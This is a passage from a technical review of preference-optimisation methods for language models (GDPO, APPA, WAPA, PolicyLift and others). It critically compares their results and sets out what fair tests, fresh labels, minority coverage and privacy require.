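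A second table in the paper's appendix gives different numbers for the same comparisons. The gain on PRISM falls from 11.2 points to 5.3, mainly because DPO's win rate is 58.7% instead of 51.1%. The log-normal version's small lead on HH with Pythia becomes a deficit of 4.3 points. Two evaluations of the same method can differ by more than 7 points, so most of the gains in the first table are too small to rely on.

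Imai and colleagues also checked subgroups of PRISM's annotators by age, gender, education and employment. With Pythia, MixDPO increased the average preference margin (the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one) across subgroups. This does not show that MixDPO gave more people the response they preferred, because a margin can grow when the policy becomes more confident about pairs it already ranked correctly.

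The learned spread of $\beta$ was generally largest on Community Alignment and smallest on HH, as one would expect from the datasets' designs. The researchers interpret this spread as a measure of how much people differ. But most pairs in these logs have only one label, which is not enough to distinguish lasting differences between people from indecision, so the spread depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

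### Stating an opinion before the response

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, deal with differences in direction. Their method, group distributional preference optimisation (GDPO), has the model choose an opinion $b$ and then write a response that expresses it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, b).$$

In the running example, the model would first produce a marker for "favours A" 60% of the time and "favours B" 40% of the time, then write the matching response. For each training example, the loss is

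$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(b \mid x)\,\|\,p^*(b \mid x)\big) - \log \pi(b \mid x) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w^b - \Delta_l^b)\big),$$

where $p^*$ gives the share of people who hold each opinion. The first term matches the model's opinions to those shares, and the second teaches the model to write the opinion out. The third is the DPO loss with the opinion added to the prompt. People who favour A and people who favour B now supply examples for different prompts, so their labels no longer cancel out.

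For the main test, GPT-3.5 turned international survey questions into short dialogues, with a response for each possible answer. The preferred responses followed each country's survey results, and the rejected ones were chosen at random. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between Pythia-2.8B's answers and each country's, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Country | SFT | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
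| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

GDPO came closest, and SFT was much closer than DPO. DPO started from the SFT model, and its distance rose quickly early in training, as expected from the earlier analysis of how DPO magnifies majorities. The methods ranked in the same order with the smaller GPT-2 Large in all three countries.

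GDPO had an advantage, however, because its loss includes the target shares, while models trained with SFT or DPO had to learn them from examples. Training with the opinion terms alone closed most of the gap, whereas training with the DPO term alone did not help the model match the shares. This supports the design, but it also means that the score measures something close to what GDPO trains on.

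The distance covers only the opinion the model states. GPT-4o found that opinion in 58% of the responses from Pythia trained on the US data, up from 47% for both SFT and DPO. So a model can state opinions in nearly perfect proportions even when about 40% of its responses don't express the stated opinion.

A second test used Amazon reviews of 692 films, with the star rating from 1 to 5 as the opinion. GDPO again matched the real ratings most closely, and its reviews fitted their ratings best. Huang and colleagues used similar data for POPE but did not include GDPO among their baselines, so nobody has shown which of the two methods handles such reviews better. Their paper cites GDPO among methods that typically work online, although GDPO trains on a fixed dataset.

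The main limits Yao and colleagues note are that each group needs its own model and that the log must contain explicit opinions. For logs without explicit opinions, they suggest using software to infer a writer's stance, but any mistakes it made would distort the target shares.

### APPA: more weight for groups that lag behind

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, modify PPO instead of DPO. Their method is federated, which means that each group keeps its raw preference data on its own computers. It works as follows:

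1. A central server has the model answer a set of survey questions and sends the answers to every group.
2. Each group scores the answers from 0 to 1 with a predictor of its own members' preferences, and returns only the scores.
3. The server keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's scores and gives the group a weight

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/0.1}}.$$

4. It combines the $N$ groups' scores $r_g$ for an answer into one reward, $\log\big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\big)$, and updates the model with PPO. When the groups' scores are already nearly equal, it uses a plain average instead.

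If two groups have running averages of 0.8 and 0.6, their weights are 12% and 88%. If their scores for the next answer are also 0.8 and 0.6, a small improvement for the second group raises the reward about 11 times as much as the same improvement for the first. The first group still has some influence, which it would lose if the server used only the lowest score.

The main result is a 28% improvement for the worst-served group on a task where Gemma-2-2B had to rank survey answers as people in different countries would. Each answer in the right position earns credit, with more credit for positions near the top.

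| | Average over countries | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.461 | 0.434 |
| SFT on the most common answer | 0.339 | 0.329 |
| PPO, average score | 0.469 | 0.359 |
| PPO, lowest score | 0.475 | 0.420 |
| APPA | 0.511 | 0.461 |

The 28% gain is a rise from 0.359 to 0.461. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, the gain for the worst-served country is 6%. On the same task with US demographic groups, APPA did not have the best worst-group score for any of the three models. SFT did slightly better with Gemma and Qwen3, and PPO trained on the lowest score did better with Llama.

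Srewa and colleagues did not test DPO, so their results cannot show whether APPA improves on it. The model also produced only rankings or lists of probabilities, not text. The group predictors supplied both the training rewards and the test targets, so a model that learned a predictor's errors about a country would get a high score.

### What a fair test would hold constant

Every method should learn from the same records. This means comparing POPE with SFT trained on every review, weighted by votes, and with DPO trained on every pair of reviews that have different vote counts. A film with ten reviews, all with different vote counts, would supply 45 pairs instead of one. POPE should also be compared with a version of its own update that sets every importance weight to 1. If that version did equally well, the weights would not be the reason for POPE's success. In the comparison with GDPO,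 SFT should also receive the target shares.

The same applies to new responses and extra models. DPO could train on new responses that DRPO's preference model has compared, with the same number for both methods. Running DRPO with and without its correction, with everything else unchanged, would then show what double robustness adds.

The methods should also move equally far from the reference model. In the running example, DPO gives A 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.1$, so a researcher can make it look balanced or extreme by the choice of $\beta$. Reporting each method over a range of settings, at matched KL divergence, would avoid this. Each setting needs several training runs, and every table should include results for the untouched model.

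The final scores should come from people who are not in the training data, and no method should have been trained on the measure used to score it. To find out who benefits, researchers need enough judgements from each group. A win rate based on 425 independent judgements has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. For a group that supplied a tenth of those judgements, the margin is about 15 points, which could hide a substantial loss. Measuring that group's win rate to within 5 points would take about 400 judgements from its members.

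## When does an old log need new responses or labels?

Better objectives and estimators cannot replace missing comparisons. If a log never contains a certain kind of response, the same labels could have come from people who would love that response or from people who would hate it. Training then has to rely on a preference model's prediction or on the reference model's existing tendencies.

A log usually has the least data on minority preferences, because few annotators hold them and few logged responses satisfy them. Suppose 10% of annotators belong to a group, and 1% of logged pairs include the kind of response this group wants. If annotators see pairs at random, a log of 10,000 comparisons has about 10 in which a member of the group judged such a response.

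### Fresh responses do not always help DPO

The obvious alternative to an old log is on-policy data, meaning fresh responses from the model in training. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* that whether it works better than a log depends on the model. They took about 61,000 logged pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of nearly 64,000 prompts with responses from several language models. The model in training then wrote two fresh responses to each of the same prompts. PairRM, a small preference model, picked the better response in every pair, logged or fresh.

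The researchers ran two rounds of DPO with each combination of logged and fresh data. The table gives the percentage of 805 test prompts on which a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's answer to GPT-4's, adjusted for answer length.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Logged | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
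| Fresh | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Logged, then logged | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Logged, then fresh | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Fresh, then logged | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

In the first round, fresh data improved Llama 3 three times as much as the log did, but improved Zephyr less than half as much as the log did. After Zephyr had trained on the log for one round, fresh data raised its score by 12.5 points, while more logged data raised it by only 3.0. The three weakest models did better with logged data throughout, but a win rate near 5% has a standard error of up to about 0.8 points here, so many of their differences could be due to chance.

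Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. A weak model rarely writes a good response, so it first needs varied examples from elsewhere. Once it writes well, the quality of the examples matters more. To check that the effect didn't depend only on who wrote the responses, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3, which had lower variety than the log but higher quality. These pairs acted much like fresh data, adding 5.4 points at the start and 8.6 after a round on the log. "Variety" here means the gap between the probabilities that a model gives the two responses in a pair, not whether they express different views.

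Before training, a developer can test whether to use fresh or logged responses. The current model answers a sample of the logged prompts, and PairRM compares each fresh response with each logged one. If the fresh responses win more than half of the time, the developer uses fresh data. They won 62% of the time for Llama 3, 23% for Phi-2, and 40% for Zephyr, which rose to 66% after Zephyr trained on the log. (The paper defines this score as the logged responses' share of wins, but the figures make sense only as the fresh responses' share.) With DPO, the test picked the better data in 14 of 15 cases, and the researchers estimate that it takes about 3% of the computation of a pass over the training data. It failed badly once with SLiC-HF, another method for training on pairs, when it favoured fresh data for a Llama 3 model that had already trained on the log. The model's win rate fell from 28.9%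 to 12.7%.

PairRM supplied all the labels, so the experiments involve no disagreement. With a mixed crowd, the same test could favour data that is useless to a minority. Suppose that in the running example the current model writes only A, while the log contains A and B equally often. Counting a tie as half a win, the fresh response would win 55% of the time, so the test would favour fresh data. But every fresh pair would consist of two As, so nobody could express a preference for B. Running the test separately for each group would reveal the problem, because the fresh response would win only 25% of the time in group 2.

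### Pooling similar people and choosing extra comparisons

If a log links each person's labels, a developer can pool the labels of people with similar preferences. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, do this for one user at a time and then select extra comparisons for that user to judge. The machine-learning conference ICML published the work in 2026 as *Offline Preference Learning with Clustering and Active Data-Augmentation*. Unlike EM-DPO, the method does not need a fixed number of groups. It assumes that each person $u$ weights $d$ known features of a response by a vector $\theta_u$ and chooses according to Bradley–Terry:

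1. Estimate each person's weights from their own comparisons, with a margin of error $c_u$. The margin is wide if the comparisons hardly vary in some feature.
2. Link two people if

$$\lVert \hat\theta_u - \hat\theta_v \rVert < \hat\gamma - \alpha\,(c_u + c_v),$$

where $\hat\gamma$ is the largest difference the developer will tolerate and $\alpha \ge 1$ sets the degree of caution.

3. Refit the user's weights to their own labels and those of everyone linked to them.
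4. Choose the policy with the highest estimated value, after a deduction for features that the pooled labels cover poorly.

With $\hat\gamma = 0.5$, $\alpha = 1$ and an estimated difference of 0.2, the rule links two people if their margins are 0.1 each but not if they are 0.2 each. People with few labels have larger margins, so they tend to remain unlinked, although they need pooling most.

Up to constants and logarithms, the resulting policy falls short of the user's best policy by at most

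$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\big(1 + \hat\gamma\sqrt{n_{\text{diff}}}\big)}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}.$$

Here $n_{\text{diff}}$ is the number of pooled labels from people whose preferences really differ from the user's. The denominator measures how much information the log contains about the least-covered direction. The term $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $M$, the sum of $\delta\delta^{\top}$ over the pooled comparisons plus a small constant term, where $\delta$ is the difference between the two responses' features. Pooling labels from more people raises the denominator but may also raise the numerator. If the responses' features don't differ along some direction in any logged pair, $\lambda_{\min}$ stays small no matter how many labels the log has.

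The constants in the proof are too conservative to guide a developer. With 768 features and 1,000 comparisons per person, as in the experiments, each margin of error would be at least about 7, although the theory assumes that two people's weights differ by at most 2. In practice, $\hat\gamma$ is a setting to tune, and the researchers found that a poor choice either grouped unrelated people together or prevented useful pooling.

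The method chooses extra comparisons by repeatedly picking the pair with the largest $\sqrt{\delta^{\top} M^{-1} \delta}$, which measures how uncertain the user's preference is. Suppose 400 pooled comparisons vary only in length and 4 vary only in religious tone, each by one unit. Ignoring the constant term, the uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$ for length and $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$ for tone, so the method picks a pair that differs in tone. Twelve such comparisons halve the uncertainty about tone. Halving it by drawing pairs in the log's original proportions would take about 1,200 comparisons.

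In the bound, $N$ selected comparisons raise $\lambda_{\min}$ by roughly $N/d^*$, where $d^*$ is the number of poorly covered directions. This assumes the developer can find two responses that differ in any desired direction. For example, if no available model writes religious replies, someone has to write one before the user can judge it.

The main test used people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The true best policy is unknown, so Liu and colleagues measured each method's shortfall against the policy fitted to the full data. With about 400 labels per person, clustering brought the shortfall close to zero, 86% lower than using each person's labels alone and 83% lower than pooling everyone's. In a second test, they started with 20% of the log and added 500 comparisons. The shortfall was 57.5% lower with selected pairs than with random ones.

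On synthetic data, the advantage over random pairs was 18.0%, and the advantage of clustering over individual labels was 3.4%. The ICML abstract's figure of "at least 57.5%" therefore matches only the Reddit results in the 2025 version. The Reddit test also included only the 42 of 76 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each. The median annotator in PRISM made 19 comparisons, so these results aren't evidence that the method works for people who have labelled little.

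### Deciding whose labels to buy

A developer with many people to serve may be able to pay for only a fraction of their labels. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA), which buys some labels from people and fills in the rest with AI predictions. A small language model reads each person's profile and predicts the probability $\hat p$ that they would prefer the first response in a pair. Three larger models make the same prediction, and their average $\hat\mu$ serves as a stand-in for the truth. The expected squared error of the AI label is then

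$$s = \hat\mu\,(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat\mu)\,\hat p^2.$$

If the small model predicts 0.9 and the larger ones average 0.6, the expected error is 0.33. If both are 0.5, the expected error is 0.25. The models agree in the second case, but a human label would still show which response the person prefers.

WAPA gives each person a score $U_i$, equal to 1 minus the average squared error of their labels, and counts human labels as having no error. It repeatedly buys the label that would raise estimated welfare most, which is approximately the one with the largest

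$$\frac{s}{M}\; w_i\,\big(\hat U_i + 0.5\big)^{\rho-1},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons per person. The developer sets the weight $w_i$, which can be higher for a chosen group, and the number $\rho \le 1$, which controls how much extra attention goes to people with inaccurate labels. At $\rho = 1$, only the weights and the expected errors matter. At $\rho = -5$, someone with a score of 0.7 gets about 2.5 times the priority of someone with a score of 0.9, other things being equal.

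Ding and colleagues proved that this step-by-step rule maximises estimated welfare exactly, because each person's successive labels bring smaller gains. The guarantee's value depends on how accurate the estimates are. If all four models make the same error about a group, the group's expected errors will look small and WAPA will buy few of its labels. Label error has the same scale for everyone, so the method does not have to compare utilities across people.

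An optional step uses the purchased labels to correct the remaining AI labels. For a given person and prompt, the corrected prediction is

$$\sum_{r} a_r\,\hat p_r + \alpha \sum_{q} b_q\,(z_q - \hat p_q).$$

The first sum averages the AI predictions for similar people without human labels. The second averages the AI's errors on similar people with human labels, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that error to add. For example, if the first average is 0.60, the average error is 0.15 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the corrected prediction is 0.675. WAPA bought human labels for comparisons where it expected the AI to be wrong, so they are not a random sample. The method therefore models how errors depend on the expected error and the original prediction, and it keeps the original AI labels unless a cautious estimate indicates that the correction helps. After training, the correction changed average results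 little but improved them for the worst-predicted people.

The main experiments obtained 20% of the labels. The people in Roleplay are synthetic, and a model produced their "human" labels, while OpinionQA contains real survey answers. The table gives scores out of 100 for one collection from each. "Lowest tenth" means the tenth of people with the lowest scores under each method, and the target group is a random tenth of the population.

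| Labels | Roleplay Africa: mean | Lowest tenth | Target group | OpinionQA Midwest: mean | Lowest tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 | 42.7 | 23.9 | 43.7 |
| 20% human, chosen at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 | 54.3 | 35.8 | 54.2 |
| WAPA, equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 | 58.4 | 39.8 | 58.2 |
| WAPA, double weight for target, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 57.9 | 40.6 | 68.3 |

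Most of the benefit for the lowest tenth came from finding AI labels that were probably wrong. With equal weights, lowering $\rho$ from 1 to −5 raised their score by less than 0.3 points on the four main Roleplay collections. On OpinionQA, the priority setting in the last row raised the lowest tenth's score by 0.9 to 3.3 points compared with equal weights, but lowered the mean by 0.4 to 0.5 points.

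Ding and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with DPO on the Roleplay labels and tested how well it predicted preferences. Under the priority setting, WAPA achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement from a full set of human labels, and 72% to 105% of the improvement for the lowest tenth. But the choice of priorities hardly affected the trained model. In two collections, each score varied by at most 0.13 points across four settings, whereas WAPA's lead over random selection was at least 0.37 points. The evidence therefore supports using WAPA to find bad AI labels more than using it to steer a model towards particular people.

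### Choosing better among the old system's responses

Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, try to improve a system without new labels. Their method, PolicyLift, works in three stages:

1. Sort the logged responses into a few categories that predict the outcome and appear across many kinds of prompt.
2. Predict the outcome of each category for each prompt, and choose the best category that the old system uses often enough.
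3. Have the old system generate responses until it produces one in the chosen category.

In the worked case, the old model gave A 80% of the time, and 94% of people approved of B. PolicyLift would choose B and sample the old model until B appeared, which would take five attempts on average. Approval would rise from 67% to 94%. If the prompt included each user's group, PolicyLift could give A to group 1 and B to group 2, and everyone would approve.

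Sorting responses into categories makes overlap much easier to achieve, because the method needs the probability of a category and not that of an exact text. Schweisthal and colleagues proved that if the chosen categories are better on average than the old system's mix, the deployed responses are better by the same amount. The new system draws from each category exactly as the old one did, so a category's average outcome stays the same. The result requires that:

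- the recorded outcome is the one the response would produce again;
- nothing outside the recorded prompt and context affects both the choice of response and the outcome;
- the old system has a reasonable chance of producing every category the new policy chooses;
- the developer can still generate responses from the old system.

The second assumption fails when users pick a model for unrecorded reasons, and randomised experiments remain the more reliable solution. The fourth rules out logs of human-written reviews. The third limits what PolicyLift can do for minorities. If the developer requires a category of response to have at least a 5% chance under the old model, the system needs at most 20 attempts on average to produce one, but it can never choose a kind of response that the old model wrote 1% of the time. The method also optimises a single outcome, so its results reflect whatever average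 over people that outcome represents.

On a benchmark of generated film text, PolicyLift raised the average simulated reward from 0.103 to 0.236. On generated headlines it gained 0.048, but assigning categories at random gained 0.040, and the difference between the two is well within the margin of error. All the rewards in these tests came from simulators or formulas. Schweisthal and colleagues leave tests with live users to future work.

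### The costs of new evidence

Fresh responses are easy to generate, but labeling them takes a lot of human work. If people had done PairRM's labeling in Sun and colleagues' experiments, they would have had to make about 61,000 comparisons for each round of fresh data, more than twice as many as PRISM contains. WAPA's 20% budget for the Roleplay Africa collection was 9,424 labels from 77 people, or about 122 each. WAPA also requires people whom the developer can contact again, and computation that the label budget doesn't include. In the Roleplay experiments, the three larger models processed about 510 million tokens.

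Experiments on live users can cost less per label but expose people to responses that may be worse. In the running example, a service that always gives A could give B to a random 5% of users. Group 1 would lose little and group 2 would gain a lot, but the developer could not know this in advance. For medical questions, a bad response could harm users, so the developer would need to screen the responses first. Paid annotators avoid this risk because they don't act on the answers, but this may also lead them to judge the answers differently than users would.

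Small groups also make experiments slow. Suppose the developer wants 400 ratings of B from a group that makes up 10% of users. If 5% of users see B, the experiment needs 80,000 users even if everyone who sees B rates it. If only 5% of them do, it needs 1.6 million.

Clustering and WAPA also create a privacy problem, because both need each person's labels to be linked. A random identifier is enough for clustering, but a long record of someone's choices about religion, politics or health may still reveal who they are. People with unusual preferences are the easiest to recognise, and linked logs are supposed to help these same people. WAPA also needs a written profile of each person. Ding and colleagues sent their profiles to models hosted by other companies, but a developer with real users would have to get permission to do this or run the larger models privately. Asking for consent protects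 people, but those who refuse may have different preferences from those who agree, which would leave another gap in the log.
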